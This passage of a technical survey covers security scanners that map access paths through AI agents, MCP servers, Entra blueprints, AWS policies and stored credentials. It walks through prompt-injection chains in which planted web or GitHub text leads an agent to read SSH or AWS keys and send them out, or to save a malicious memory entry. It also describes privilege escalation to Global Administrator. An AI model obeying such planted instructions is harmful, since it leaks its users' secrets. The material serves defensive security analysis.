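A maker can also turn off sign-in for the agent itself, so that anyone with the link can use it. This is reasonable for an agent that answers questions about a shop's opening hours. But if the agent also uses its maker's credentials, the path no longer has to start from an account:

anonymous caller → public agent → maker → resource

Shamir calls this an anonymous-to-authenticated bridge. Microsoft uses a help desk agent to show how such a bridge might arise. A member of the support team connects the agent to an internal database through an MCP tool so it can look up customer information. The same person then turns off authentication, assuming that only colleagues will use the agent. Microsoft finds more than half of its ten common configuration mistakes in this agent, and writes that security teams rarely get any signal when someone creates one like it.

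Shamir's objection rests on the clean source principle, which requires that whatever an identity's security depends on be at least as trustworthy as the identity itself. An agent that strangers can instruct isn't trustworthy enough for an employee's account to depend on. Public access and the maker's sign-in may both be intentional, and different teams may review the two settings on different administration pages.

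A list of public agents and a list of agents with maker credentials would be enough to find these bridges. The graph also shows the rest of the path, so a security team can start with the agents whose makers have access to something important.

### Flows that drop the user's identity

A Power Automate flow is an automated series of steps. An agent can call a flow as a tool, and that flow can call another. According to Microsoft's *Share a cloud flow*, all users of a flow share any connection embedded in it. The owner can instead require people who run the flow to provide their own connections, so that it acts as the person running it.

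Suppose an employee asks an agent to arrange a refund. The agent calls a refund flow, which calls a payment flow, which writes to the finance system through a connection that a finance clerk set up:

employee → agent → refund flow → payment flow → connection → clerk → finance system

The finance system checks the clerk's rights when it decides whether to allow the payment. The employee's identity determined only whether they could use the agent.

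Following Microsoft's advice can lead to the same result. When many people need a flow, Microsoft recommends giving them run-only access, which lets them start the flow but not see or change its design. This protects the flow from tampering, but if the connection is embedded, it also lets all of them act through the clerk's account, within the flow's steps.

The extension can draw this path only as far as the connection. It has edges from agents to flows, from one flow to another and from flows to connections, but Shamir lists access from a connection to an identity among the relationships it doesn't create. An analyst therefore has to look up whose account the connection uses. The extension also omits run-only access, so an employee who can start the refund flow directly, without the agent, would have no path to it in the graph.

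### Blueprints that control several identities

A path through an identity blueprint is more like Alice's path through Active Directory, because an attacker has to take something over first.

Entra Agent ID divides an agent's account into layers. The blueprint is a template that holds the credentials. A blueprint principal represents the blueprint in each tenant (one organization's Entra directory) that uses it. The blueprint principal creates agent identities, which hold the permissions. Datadog Security Labs' three-post series *Entra Agent ID* (2026) gives a limit of 250 agent identities per blueprint in each tenant.

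A program that wants to act as an agent identity first signs in with the blueprint's credential and requests a token for that particular identity. It then exchanges this token for another, with which it can call a service as the agent. The same credential works for every identity under the blueprint, so anyone who can add a credential can act as any of them:

blueprint owner → blueprint → agent identities → everything those identities can reach

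Here too, each setting can be valid on its own. Suppose twelve agents share a blueprint. Eleven read calendars, and one manages a storage account. The blueprint needs an owner who can renew its credentials, and the twelfth agent needs its storage permissions. But the owner, who may have taken the role to support the calendar agents, can now reach the storage account too.

Compass Security (2026) tested this part of the model with about 460 attempts to change blueprints, blueprint principals and agent identities, of which 60 succeeded. Blueprint owners, Agent ID Administrators and AI Administrators could make every change to a blueprint that Compass tried. Application Administrators, who can add credentials to ordinary applications, had no control over these objects. A scanner that reused its rules for ordinary applications would therefore draw false edges from the Application Administrator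 role.

Microsoft blocks some powerful permissions for agents, but Compass assigned 944 of the 1,041 permissions it tried. It classed six of these as dangerous, and it found no restrictions on the Azure roles an agent identity could hold. In one demonstration, an attacker with a blueprint owner's account used an agent identity to become Global Administrator, a role with control over the whole tenant.

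Datadog Security Labs demonstrated a similar attack across two tenants. The attacker controlled an Agent ID Administrator at a parent company and added a credential to a blueprint there. That blueprint had no agent identities in the parent's tenant, but a subsidiary had used it to create an agent that could help users regain access to their accounts. The attacker used that agent to become Global Administrator of the subsidiary. A graph of the parent's tenant alone would have shown a blueprint that led to no agents. The powerful agent would have appeared in a graph of the subsidiary's tenant, but that graph would have lacked the blueprint's credentials and the accounts that could add them. Datadog Security Labs explained that an outside blueprint's credentials don't appear in the tenant that uses it.

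Both companies also found that an agent identity can have permissions that aren't listed on it. It inherits a permission if its blueprint allows that permission to be inherited and an administrator has granted it to the blueprint principal. Entra adds the permission only when it issues a token, so a scanner has to read the blueprint and its principal as well as the agent identity. Datadog describes inheritance only for permissions to act on behalf of a user, but Compass obtained a token with an inherited permission that the agent could use on its own, which is more useful to an attacker. Compass's scanner, EntraFalcon, includes inherited permissions, but Shamir's list doesn't mention them.

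This research confirms that whoever controls a blueprint controls its agents, but neither company tested BloodHound's extension. Compass spent only about two weeks on its study and didn't consider Conditional Access, the Entra policies that can block a sign-in depending on its circumstances.

### Leaving out what the collector can't confirm

The extension draws an `AZAgent_ActsAs` edge only if it confirms that the agent uses a credential mode other than on-behalf-of. With on-behalf-of access, the user's own rights apply, so the identity doesn't change. If the collector can't determine the mode, the extension draws no edge.

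Shamir's reason is that Microsoft's platforms don't make every relevant setting available to a program that collects data. The extension therefore omits a relationship until SpecterOps can collect and validate it reliably. The stated gaps are:

- the sharing of connections between users
- access from a connection to an identity
- run-only access to flows
- several relationships that arise when people use Foundry, as opposed to administering it
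- Foundry's agents and their identities, the connections and roles inside a Foundry project, and links between agents

Shamir argues that a graph is useful only if its edges have "defensible semantics", and that its purpose isn't to be as large as possible. A graph built to this standard can miss real access. Suppose a company has 100 Copilot Studio agents. The collector confirms that 40 use maker credentials and 30 use on-behalf-of access. It can't determine the mode of the other 30, of which 15 use maker credentials. In total, 55 agents act as their makers, but the collector has confirmed only 40 of them.

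| Rule for unknown modes | Edges drawn | Correct edges | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| draw no edge | 40 | 40 | 100% | 73% |
| draw an edge | 70 | 55 | 79% | 100% |

Precision is the share of drawn edges that are real, and coverage is the share of real edges that the tool draws. Coverage of whole paths can be much lower than coverage of single edges. If a path needs two such edges and the tool has an independent 73% chance of finding each, it finds the whole path about 53% of the time.

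The conservative rule suits a security team that has to persuade people to change their agents, because the team can defend each path it reports. It's less useful for showing that an agent can't reach the payroll database, because a missing acts-as edge can mean either that the agent uses on-behalf-of access or that the collector couldn't determine the access mode. The graph could distinguish the two cases if it recorded unknown modes as a separate kind of edge that path searches ignore.

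### How AWSHound evaluates permissions

SpecterOps took a different approach to uncertainty in AWSHound, an open-source collector for Amazon Web Services (AWS) that it released in August 2026. AWSHound isn't specific to agents, but if a tool server holds an AWS role, AWSHound can help determine whether the credential opens the resource, which is the last condition of the derivation rule.

SpecterOps' *AWSHound* (2026) explains that the collector first copies the account's policies and settings, using only read requests. It then evaluates them offline and draws an edge only if the effective permission comes out as Allow. For each identity, the evaluation works roughly as follows:

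1. Combine everything that the identity's own policies and its groups' policies allow.
2. Keep only what the identity's permissions boundary also allows. A boundary is a ceiling that can't grant anything itself.
3. Keep only what the organization's policies allow at every level, from the whole organization down to the account.
4. Remove anything that one of these policies explicitly denies.
5. Check the resource's own policy, if the service uses one.

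If A₁ to Aₙ are the sets of actions that the identity's policies allow, B is the boundary, S₁ to Sₖ are the organization's limits at each level and D is the set of denied actions, the first four steps give:

effective permissions = ((A₁ ∪ … ∪ Aₙ) ∩ B ∩ S₁ ∩ … ∩ Sₖ) − D

The last step depends on the service. To take on a role, an identity needs permission from both its own policies and the role's trust policy. An identity can access a storage bucket in its own account if either its policies or the bucket's policy grants permission, but it needs permission from both to access a bucket in another account. Encryption keys have separate rules that start from the key's own policy.

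SpecterOps gives the example of a deployment role whose policy allows it to create Lambda functions, which are programs that AWS runs on request, and to assign any role to them. The policy alone would let it create a function that runs as an administrator. However, the role's boundary allows only certain Lambda and logging actions, which don't include assigning roles, so AWSHound removes that permission and draws no edge. The restriction is easy to overlook because neither the policy nor the boundary contains a denial. A scanner that read only the role's own policy would report an escalation that can't happen. SpecterOps writes that IAMhounddog, a similar open-source tool, doesn't apply boundaries or organization policies.

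AWSHound also keeps some facts in the graph that aren't steps on a path, so path searches follow only 36 of its 156 kinds of edge. For example, `AWS_Trusts` records that a role's trust policy names an identity. Searches ignore this edge because the identity also needs permission on its own side. If both sides allow the access, AWSHound adds `AWS_CanAssumeRole`, which searches follow.

An Allow from this evaluation still isn't certain. Some policies depend on details of the actual request, such as the caller's network address or whether the caller used multi-factor authentication. AWSHound evaluates policies offline, without these details, so it treats such conditions as unknown. It keeps permissions it can't rule out and ignores denials it can't confirm. SpecterOps therefore calls the resulting paths hypothetical. The edges retain the conditions so an analyst can see what else an attacker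 would need.

AWSHound thus draws some uncertain edges that the Entra extension would leave out. One justification is that AWSHound has the policy and lacks only the circumstances of the request, which an attacker may be able to arrange, whereas the Entra collector may lack the setting itself. AWSHound takes the Entra extension's more cautious approach to encryption keys, assuming no access if it couldn't collect a key's policy. But if it couldn't collect the organization's policies, it works out access without them. Those policies can only take permissions away, so the graph may then contain edges that AWS would block.

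The collector doesn't gather permission sets from IAM Identity Center (AWS's central sign-in service) or the rules that control network traffic, and it finds access to encryption keys only within a single account. But it can handle a large organization. In one run on more than 500 accounts, it produced about 10.5 million edges in roughly 15 minutes of processing.

### Evidence of accuracy

SpecterOps gives no accuracy figures for the Entra extension or AWSHound. Its *Attack Path Management Comes to AWS* (2026) covers the AWS extension for BloodHound Enterprise and states that false positives are "kept to near zero", but describes no test. If that extension treats unknown conditions as AWSHound does, the claim depends on whether a path counts as a false positive when its conditions can't be met.

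SpecterOps demonstrates AWSHound with two attack paths in an organization that its developers built to contain them. This demonstration shows that the tool can find such paths, but not how many it misses in a real organization. SpecterOps asks users to report any path they don't believe, because reports of wrong edges help it correct the evaluation.

Independent tests of AWSHound's coverage would be fairly easy to run. Before AWSHound's release, Datadog Security Labs compiled a catalogue of 65 ways to gain extra privileges in AWS, including 27 that none of the open-source tools it evaluated detected. It also provides test environments with scripts that carry out the attacks, so a tester could run AWSHound on those environments and count the paths it finds. Measuring precision would require environments with apparent paths that don't work, such as the one the deployment role's boundary blocks.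 To test the Entra extension, a tester could build agents with each credential mode, use them from an account with no rights of its own, and compare the data they return with the edges in the graph.

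## Scanners that build the graph from configuration files

BloodHound's collectors get their data from Entra and AWS, which keep central records of who has which rights. A developer's laptop has no such record, but it has the configuration files of Claude Code, Cursor and other hosts. The scanners agent-bom, MCPhound and Dolphin LLC's *AgentHound* build an access graph mainly from these files. They differ most in where their paths begin. agent-bom starts from a known flaw in a software package, and AgentHound starts from places where an attacker can feed text to the model. MCPhound looks for servers that are dangerous only in combination.

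### From a flawed package to an agent

agent-bom is an open-source program that lists the components of an AI system and works out what each one can reach. "BOM" stands for bill of materials. (Agent-BOM, with capitals, is something else, a graph representation from a 2026 research paper.)

According to agent-bom's *AI Infrastructure Scanning*, the scanner supports 29 kinds of MCP client. A local scan records agents, servers, packages and the names of environment variables that hold credentials. It can also read a project's lockfiles, which list the exact package versions the project installs. The scanner sends package names and versions to OSV, a public database of software flaws, and gets back any matching CVEs (entries in the standard catalogue of known flaws).

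Tools are harder to find. The developers of agent-bom promise that the scanner never executes MCP servers, so an ordinary scan can't request their tool lists, but it can look the tools up in a built-in registry. According to a copy of the version 0.70.7 README on Glama, a directory of MCP servers, the registry covers more than 427 servers and includes risk levels and tool lists. The registry's tool list for a server may not match the version on the laptop. A separate command, `introspect`, fetches the tool list from a live server.

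agent-bom's *Architecture* shows the main edges in the graph:

| Edge | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| `uses` | agent | server |
| `depends_on` | server | package |
| `affects` | CVE | package |
| `vulnerable_to` | server | CVE |
| `exposes_cred` | server | credential name |
| `provides_tool` | server | tool |
| `reaches_tool` | credential name | tool |

The README traces one flaw through these edges, using made-up details:

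1. A critical flaw affects version 9.0.0 of `better-sqlite3`, a database package.
2. An MCP server called `sqlite-mcp`, which runs as root, depends on that version.
3. Cursor, a code editor with an agent, uses `sqlite-mcp` and three other servers.
4. The chain lists three credentials: `ANTHROPIC_KEY`, `DB_URL` and `AWS_SECRET`.
5. It also lists four tools: `query_db`, `read_file`, `write_file` and `run_shell`.

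The output recommends upgrading the package to version 11.7.0, which removes the flaw and with it the whole chain.

Step 4 is justified if the flaw lets an attacker run code inside the server, because a process can read all its own environment variables, including those its tools never use. A flaw that only crashes the server exposes none of them, so agent-bom checks the flaw's category and leaves out credential exposure for crashes. For some Python, npm and Go packages, it can also check whether a program reaches the vulnerable function.

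The chain can still understate the damage. An attacker who runs code as root can read key files all over the disk, and a list of environment variables doesn't include those files. In the DBHub example, the password was in the command's arguments, so a list of variable names wouldn't include it either.

It's also unclear how far step 4 extends. agent-bom's *Blast Radius* counts the credentials "accessible through those agents", which could include the credentials of Cursor's other three servers. But the architecture diagram attaches credentials only to the vulnerable server. The README's example also fits this narrower reading, since it lists four tools for an agent that has twelve.

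### The blast-radius score

agent-bom gives each CVE a blast-radius score from 0 to 10. The documentation lists six inputs but not their weights:

- the CVSS base score, a standard rating of the flaw's severity
- the EPSS score, an estimate of how likely attackers are to exploit the flaw
- whether the flaw is in KEV, the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of flaws that attackers have already exploited
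- the number of affected agents
- the number of exposed credentials
- the scope of tool access

The first three describe the flaw and would be the same in any company. The other three describe the surroundings, but none of them measures what a credential gives access to. A key for a weather service and a key for the company's whole cloud account would each add one to the credential count. Two servers could therefore get similar scores even if a break-in at one would do far more damage than a break-in at the other.

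A local scan finds which servers an agent may use, which tools they probably offer and which credentials they seem to hold. It provides little evidence for the derivation rule's last condition, that the credential opens the resource. agent-bom can provide some of this evidence by separately scanning a cloud account, if the user supplies read-only access.

The scanner also assigns the blast-radius score to a vulnerability rather than to an agent. If DBHub and all its packages were up to date, DBHub would have no CVE to score, even if the connection string contained the database administrator's password. The agent could read and delete everything in the database, but the score would not reflect that access.

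Later versions also rank whole paths. According to Glama's copy of the README for version 0.111.0, they rank paths first by the quality of the evidence, then by whether attackers have exploited a flaw on the path, and then by severity. Evidence confidence, a combined risk score and the number of credentials come after that. A severe path with weak evidence can therefore rank below a less severe one with good evidence, which seems the right order for a team deciding what to fix first.

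### Moving between servers through shared agents

A second function, `context_graph`, comes closer to showing transitive access. Glama's *Context Graph* describes it as finding what else becomes reachable if an attacker takes over a given agent. The function runs a breadth-first search from one agent or from all of them. The user can set the maximum depth from one to six hops, and the default is four. It returns the nodes and edges, the paths for lateral movement (moving from one compromised component to the next) and some statistics.

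In the simplest case, one agent, such as Cursor, uses two servers, one for a database and one for GitHub. An attacker who controls the database server can return text with instructions for Cursor to do something with GitHub, so the attacker can reach the GitHub server even though the two servers never communicate directly.

Now add Claude Desktop, which uses the same GitHub server and also a mail server. A search from Cursor could go like this:

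| Distance | Node | What the hop needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | GitHub server | Cursor's configuration entry |
| 2 | Claude Desktop | planted text that Claude Desktop reads from GitHub and obeys |
| 3 | mail server | Claude Desktop's configuration entry |
| 4 | the mail server's credential | a way to get the mail server to use or reveal it |

The credential is just within the default depth. A breadth-first search counts each hop equally, even though the second depends on what a model does with an instruction from a stranger and the other two are in a configuration file.

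A server "shared" by two hosts may not be a single running program. If the GitHub server is local, Cursor and Claude Desktop normally start separate copies of it, and taking over one copy doesn't give an attacker control of the other. The attacker needs something both copies use, such as the same GitHub account. If the server is remote, both hosts may be connected to the same program. A graph that merges all entries with the same server name into one node shows the same path in both cases.

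### What a scan establishes

agent-bom's developers are frank about these limits. The project page for version 0.115.6, from November 2026, states that credential references are names and that "recorded relationships do not prove exploitation or successful data access". It also warns that "incomplete evidence is not a clean result", so a scan with no findings doesn't show that an agent is safe. In the sample dashboard, dashed lines mark links that the program modelled and did not observe.

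agent-bom's wording hasn't always been this careful. Its *AI-BOM coverage map* claims that static edges can prove reachability and exposure, and that only live behaviour needs evidence from a running system. That's too strong for a credential, because the variable may be empty or the key may have expired. The README for version 0.111.0 states instead that modelled paths do not establish effective access. The developers also changed the labels in their `sqlite-mcp` example. An earlier README has "Credentials exposed" and "Tools at risk", while a later copy at Socket, a software security company, has "Credential env names visible" and "Reachable tools", which describe what the scanner has found.

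msaad00, the GitHub account that published the project, listed 7,239 tests for version 0.86.3. One test checks that every CVE in the bundled demo is a real match for the package version shown, and the developers also feed random input to some of the parsers to find crashes. This testing is good reason to trust the package matching, but it doesn't measure how many of the derived paths an attacker could follow. To measure that, somebody would have to set up agents with known access and compare the derived paths with it.

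### AgentHound and the number of paths

AgentHound reads the configuration files of Claude Desktop and Cursor, together with tool lists in the format that `tools/list` returns. It can't yet collect those lists from live servers, but Dolphin LLC has this on its roadmap. The program builds a graph in memory from this data and adds the places where an attacker's text could enter, such as a chat, a web page or a poisoned tool description. It then lists every path from one of these entry points to a sink, a node where harm can occur, and scores each path's severity from 0 to 10. The user can view the results as a table on the command line, as JSON or as an interactive diagram.

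The README gives this path as an example:

chat input → Claude Desktop → filesystem server → `~/.aws/credentials` → `send_email` → attacker

The edge from the AWS credentials file to `send_email` is labelled "calls", but it represents the model reading the file and then putting its contents into an email. That is a claim about data movement, which needs different evidence from a claim about access. The file's existence may also be an assumption. A configuration entry can name the directories a server may open, but it doesn't list the files in them, so a scanner that reads only configuration and tool lists can't confirm that the credentials file is there.

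Dolphin LLC's published sample has 38 nodes, 41 edges and 72 attack paths, of which 3 are critical, 48 high and 21 medium. A manager reading that summary might well conclude that the system has 72 problems, 51 of them serious.

The paths must overlap heavily, so that conclusion would be wrong. Dolphin LLC doesn't break the total down, but an invented graph of nearly the same size shows how this happens. Its 38 nodes are four entry points, one agent, five servers, ten tools and 18 resources. Each entry point leads to the agent, the agent uses every server, each tool belongs to one server and each resource is open to one tool, which takes only 37 edges. Every entry point can lead to every resource, so there are 4 × 18 = 72 paths. Each path has four edges, and an average edge is on about eight paths.

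Small changes to this graph have odd effects on the count:

| Change | Paths | Resources within reach |
|---|---|---|
| none | 72 | 18 |
| add a fifth entry point | 90 | 18 |
| remove one entry point | 54 | 18 |
| remove access to one resource | 68 | 17 |
| remove access to six resources | 48 | 12 |

If four entry points each have one path to the same 12 resources, the scanner counts 48 paths. Adding a fifth entry point raises the count to 60 but puts no new resource at risk. Removing one of the four lowers the count by 12, even though the attacker can still reach every resource through the other three. Removing all access to the payroll database lowers it by only four. Severity counts can mislead in the same way, because all 48 paths could be rated high-severity and still lead to only 12 resources.

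Grouping the 72 paths by resource, with the starting points listed under each, would reduce them to 18 findings. Keeping only the shortest path between each starting point and resource wouldn't shorten the list, because each path already joins a different pair. To choose a fix, a team could group the paths by the edge they share, since cutting the connection between the agent and one server may remove a dozen paths.

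The sample output comes from an environment bundled with the program, so its numbers don't describe any real company. Dolphin LLC doesn't report testing whether the paths work.

### MCPhound's dangerous pairs

Ramsay Design's *Your MCP Servers Are Safe. Your Config Isn't* presents MCPhound as a scanner for the combination of servers in a configuration. The main example pairs a filesystem server that can access the whole disk (its path argument is `/`) with a fetch server that retrieves web pages.

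Each server behaves as intended when checked alone. The filesystem server can read an SSH key but has no tool for sending it anywhere, and the fetch server can contact any address but has no tool for reading local files. If one agent is connected to both, a hidden instruction on a web page could get it to read the key and then request a URL on the attacker's site that contains the key. The servers never exchange messages directly. The host passes the filesystem server's output to the model, which then writes the fetch server's input.

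MCPhound represents this with a host relay node that has edges to and from every tool. The rest of the graph consists of servers, their tools, capabilities such as `file_read` and `network_out`, the data each server can access, outside destinations, and edges that show where untrusted text can enter. The program has 16 attack patterns, each with an entry capability and an exit capability. For each pattern, it runs a breadth-first search for a path from the entry capability on one server to the exit capability on another. The file-and-fetch pair matches the pattern `TRIFECTA-FILE-NET`.

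Two more of Ramsay Design's pairs show that the danger isn't always a leak:

- **Filesystem and Git:** the agent writes a file that makes Git run the attacker's command at the next checkout. (Git takes the command itself from its own configuration, so the agent would have to change that too, which a server with access to the whole disk allows.)
- **Fetch and memory:** a web page gets the agent to save a malicious "reminder" in its long-term memory, and every later session starts with it.

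Because these findings belong to pairs of servers, they can grow much faster than the list of servers. Ramsay Design gives an average of four servers per client, which makes six pairs. Ten servers make 45 pairs, and an eleventh adds ten more. This is a problem for approving servers one at a time, because a filesystem server that passed review in March can become part of a leak in June when somebody adds a fetch server, even though the filesystem server hasn't changed.

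A configuration scanner can also miss a risky combination of tools when one of them is built into the agent. Claude Code, for example, can read files and run commands without any MCP server. Adding a fetch server to it creates much the same risk as pairing a filesystem server with a fetch server, but a scanner that checks only the `mcpServers` entries would find only the fetch server.

Ramsay Design supports the argument with four incidents from 2025 and says that each exploited an interaction between components. Two fit that description. An attack on a WhatsApp server combined reading and sending messages, and one on a GitHub server moved private data from one tool to another. The other two, a command injection flaw in the package `mcp-remote` and a path traversal flaw in the server registry Smithery, look like ordinary flaws in single programs, which a conventional scanner could find.

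MCPhound and mcp-audit both look at pairs, though Ramsay Design calls MCPhound the first scanner to do so. mcp-audit's *Privacy-first security scanner for MCP server configurations* describes a similar method with seven dangerous pairs. Security researchers call such combinations toxic flows. The mcphound package on PyPI, the Python package index, is a different project that checks configurations against a set of rules.

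### How MCPhound scores and fixes a path

MCPhound gives each node on a path a friction value, meant to express how hard it is to get data through it. Official servers without known flaws should have high friction, and community servers with known flaws low friction. The score is then:

path risk = (1 − lowest friction on the path) × hop decay

The hop decay reduces the score of paths longer than two hops. Ramsay Design gives it as 0.85ⁿ for n hops, so a path of three hops could score at most 0.61.

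Using the lowest friction is hard to justify. An attacker has to get through every node on the path, so the hardest one ought to matter most. If both servers on a path have a friction of 0.05, the path scores 0.95, and raising one server's friction to 0.90 doesn't change that score.

The sample output also shows a path between two official servers with a lowest friction of 0.05 and a risk of 0.95, although official servers should have high friction. Ramsay Design doesn't explain this. The 0.05 may belong to the host relay, which is also on the path. If so, every two-hop path between servers would score at least 0.95, however trusted the servers are.

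MCPhound also suggests repairs. It finds the nodes that are on the most paths, then looks for a small set of changes that breaks every path by repeatedly choosing the change that breaks the most remaining paths. This greedy method is fast but doesn't always find the smallest set. In the sample, it recommends restricting the filesystem server to the project directory. That protects the SSH key and reduces the risk, but the agent can still read files and send web requests, so it can leak whatever is in the project, including any passwords there.

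Ramsay Design reports no accuracy test for MCPhound, though other developers have shown that such a test is feasible. Another scanner, mcp-guard, comes with a benchmark of 11 lab servers and 24 expected findings, and its developers publish the hits, misses and false alarms of several tools. A benchmark for MCPhound would need whole configurations, including pairs that look dangerous but aren't.

### Facts and guesses in the same graph

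A path from any of these scanners can mix facts from a configuration file with guesses about a program's behaviour, and one wrong guess makes the whole path false.

| Claim | Usual basis | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may use the server | configuration entry | the host ignores the entry or never starts the server |
| The server depends on a certain package version | lockfile, or a lookup of the current version | the laptop runs an older copy |
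| The server offers a tool | registry or `tools/list` | the list is out of date or changes during a session |
| The tool can read files or send data | name, description or capability tag | the code does more, or less, than the name suggests |
| The server holds a credential | name of an environment variable | the variable is empty or the key has expired |
| The credential opens a resource | guess from the variable's name | the key opens something else, or much more |
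| One tool's output can steer another tool | assumption about the model | the model ignores the instruction |

The fourth row causes the most trouble for AgentHound and MCPhound, which depend on knowing what a tool can do. MCPhound creates its tool nodes from real definitions when it has them and otherwise infers them from capability tags. Even real definitions need interpretation. A "fetch" tool can send out a stolen key in the address of a web request, although its name suggests that it only brings data in. A scanner that judged the tool by its name might leave out `network_out` and miss the entire attack. The "Google Maps" server that Bühler and colleagues reproduced is a worse case, because its harmless description hid malicious code.

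A tool's name can also suggest more access than the tool has. A tool called `send_report` may only be able to write to one internal mailbox, and a `read_file` tool may be limited to a folder of public documents. If a scanner treats both as general-purpose tools, it produces a critical path that nobody can use. BloodHound's extension for Microsoft agents avoids many such errors by leaving out edges it can't confirm. A configuration scanner that followed the same rule would draw very few edges, because a configuration file seldom confirms what a tool can do.

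Keeping the guesses and labeling them is more practical. agent-bom lets users inspect the source and kind of evidence behind each relationship. MCPhound's sample output has no field for this. It scores the path from `read_file` to `fetch` at 0.95 without indicating whether the two capabilities came from the servers' own definitions or from tags.

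## AIHound and credentials stored on workstations

agent-bom records the names of environment variables that hold credentials. AIHound, an open-source scanner from the security company Netwrix, also reads the values. This makes it possible to find one key in two agents' configuration files, even if each file gives the key a different name.

### Where the secrets are

AIHound searches a developer's machine for secrets that AI assistants and tool servers have left there. Netwrix's *AIHound*, the project page for version 3.2.3, lists scanners for 29 AI tools. They don't have to search the whole disk, because each assistant keeps its credentials in a predictable place. Netwrix's *Your AI coding assistant is leaking secrets* (2026) gives the locations for 14 products, including these:

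| Product | Location | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on Linux | `~/.claude/.credentials.json` | plain text, but only the owner can read the file |
| Claude Code on macOS | Keychain, the system's password store | encryption |
| Continue.dev | `~/.continue/config.json` | plain text by default |
| Cursor's MCP servers | `~/.cursor/mcp.json` | plain text, if the user pasted a token into the file |
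| GitHub Copilot in VS Code | `state.vscdb`, a small database | encryption, but any program the user runs can get the key |

A file that lists MCP servers is especially useful to a thief because it can hold secrets for several services. Netwrix's example has entries for GitHub, Azure DevOps, Slack and a database, and a program that can read the file gets all four secrets. Netwrix cites the security company Trend Micro, which found that 48% of 19,402 MCP server implementations recommend storing credentials in plain text. Netwrix later writes that almost half of MCP servers do store them that way, but the finding doesn't show this, since users can ignore the recommendation.

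AIHound rates each finding by how the machine stores the secret. A plain-text secret is "critical" if every user of the machine can read the file and "high" if only the owner can. Secrets in environment variables or the operating system's password store are "medium", and those in encrypted files are "low". Like agent-bom's credential count, the rating doesn't account for what a secret gives access to, so a production database password can rank below a key for a weather service.

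Netwrix's sample output doesn't quite follow the definitions. It rates Claude Code's access token critical and its refresh token high, although both are in the same file. Netwrix considers the refresh token more dangerous, because an access token expires after about an hour and a refresh token can be used to get new ones.

### The chain in BloodHound

AIHound can export its findings in OpenGraph, the format in which BloodHound accepts data from other programs. Netwrix's *Exporting AIHound Data to BloodHound CE* explains how to upload the file and search it. The main chain runs from an assistant to a server, from the server to a credential and from the credential to a service:

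| Edge | Example | Likely evidence |
|---|---|---|
| `UsesMCPServer` | Cursor → GitHub server | an entry in Cursor's configuration file |
| `RequiresCredential` | GitHub server → `GITHUB_TOKEN` | the `env` field of that entry |
| `Authenticates` | `GITHUB_TOKEN` → GitHub | the variable's name or the format of the key |

Netwrix calls Cursor an "AI tool", so a "tool" in this graph is an agent, not a function that a server offers. The chain has no step for those functions. It also stops at the service, so it can show that Cursor has a GitHub token but not which repositories the token gives access to. Other edges lead to data stores, but Netwrix defines these as conversation history, models and training data, which would not include a company's customer table.

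Netwrix supplies 29 ready-made searches in Cypher, BloodHound's query language. One of them looks for the blast radius of badly stored credentials. It starts from every credential that AIHound rated critical, follows one to four edges in the direction they point (`[*1..4]` in Cypher), and returns each route. Because the rating depends on how a credential is stored, the search leaves out a production database password in a file that only its owner can read. Removing the condition on the rating would include that password.

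The guide's example custom search looks for `AICredential` nodes, without the `AIHound_` prefix. If the imported nodes have only the prefixed names, the search returns nothing, and a user could wrongly conclude that the machine has no critical credentials.

### Finding the same key twice

Developers often paste one key into several files. Netwrix's collection includes a search called Same Secret Sprawl, which finds credentials that appear in more than one place. The guide doesn't specify how AIHound compares credentials, but a scanner can compare them without displaying them.

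The usual method is a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short fingerprint. The same text always produces the same fingerprint, and different texts almost never share one. A scanner can therefore discard the secrets and keep only the fingerprints, which it compares to find matches.

Ordinary hashing is safe enough for a long random key, because nobody can try all the possibilities. It doesn't protect a password like `summer2026`, since anyone who has the graph can hash a list of common passwords and compare the results. A keyed hash prevents this by mixing in a secret value that the scanner keeps out of the export. Matching keys across several laptops requires every copy of the scanner to use the same secret value.

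Comparing the redacted keys would be less reliable. AIHound displays a Claude Code token as `sk-ant-oat01-Z...eAAA`, and most of the visible part is a prefix that other tokens of the same kind share.

The scanner also has to isolate the secret before it computes the fingerprint, or the same secret could produce different fingerprints. One file may contain a bare token and another the same token after the word "Bearer", while DBHub's password is in the middle of a connection string. Matching references by their text could treat unrelated keys as the same key, because two files can both contain `${GITHUB_TOKEN}` but receive different values when the agents start.

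### Two agents, three files and one reused key

Suppose a developer called Ana uses Cursor and Claude Code, and her machine has these files:

| File | Agent | Server | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| `~/.cursor/mcp.json` | Cursor | `code` | key A, a GitHub token |
| `~/.claude.json` | Claude Code | `issues` | key A again |
| `~/.claude.json` | Claude Code | `sales` | a database password |
| `.mcp.json` in a project | Claude Code | `releases` | key B, another GitHub token for Ana's account |

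A scanner that reads only variable names finds three GitHub credentials and can't tell whether any are the same. One that compares fingerprints can merge the two copies of key A into a single node:

Cursor → `code` → key A → GitHub

Claude Code → `issues` → key A → GitHub

Anyone who steals Cursor's file can now use GitHub with all the rights that Claude Code's `issues` server has there. Ana can't protect key A by restricting access to Claude Code's file if every user of the machine can read the copy in Cursor's. If GitHub's log identifies callers only by their token, an investigator can't tell which of the two agents made a request.

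Finding key A in both files doesn't give Cursor a route to the sales database, because the key doesn't open Claude Code's file, `~/.claude.json`. If a graph joined the two files with a two-way "same secret" edge, a search could wrongly go from Cursor's file to Claude Code's file and on to the database password. Merging the copies of the key avoids this as long as the edges run only from each file to the key. Cursor may still be able to open `~/.claude.json` because it runs under Ana's account, but the graph needs a separate edge for that.

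Keys A and B both authenticate as Ana, but same-secret detection doesn't link them because their fingerprints differ. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that a Git user can create any number of access tokens, each with its own permissions and expiry date. If Ana revokes key A after a theft, Cursor loses access to GitHub, but Claude Code and anyone who has copied the project file can still get in with key B.

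To connect the keys, a scanner must identify the account each belongs to, perhaps from a user name in the file or by querying GitHub. Overwatch's *Graph Model*, which describes a graph of findings from security tests, includes a field for the user on each credential node. A search could use such a field to group keys A and B under Ana. But the keys should remain separate nodes, because one may give access to every repository and the other to just a single repository.

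### Present, valid and permitted

The `Authenticates` edge from key A to GitHub could stand for any of three claims, and each needs different evidence:

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed | Does AIHound test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The credential is present | key A is in Cursor's file | the contents of the file | yes |
| The credential is valid | GitHub accepts key A today | a successful sign-in | no, though it reports some expiry dates |
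| The credential grants a permission | key A can delete the payments repository | GitHub's record of the key's rights, or an attempt | no |

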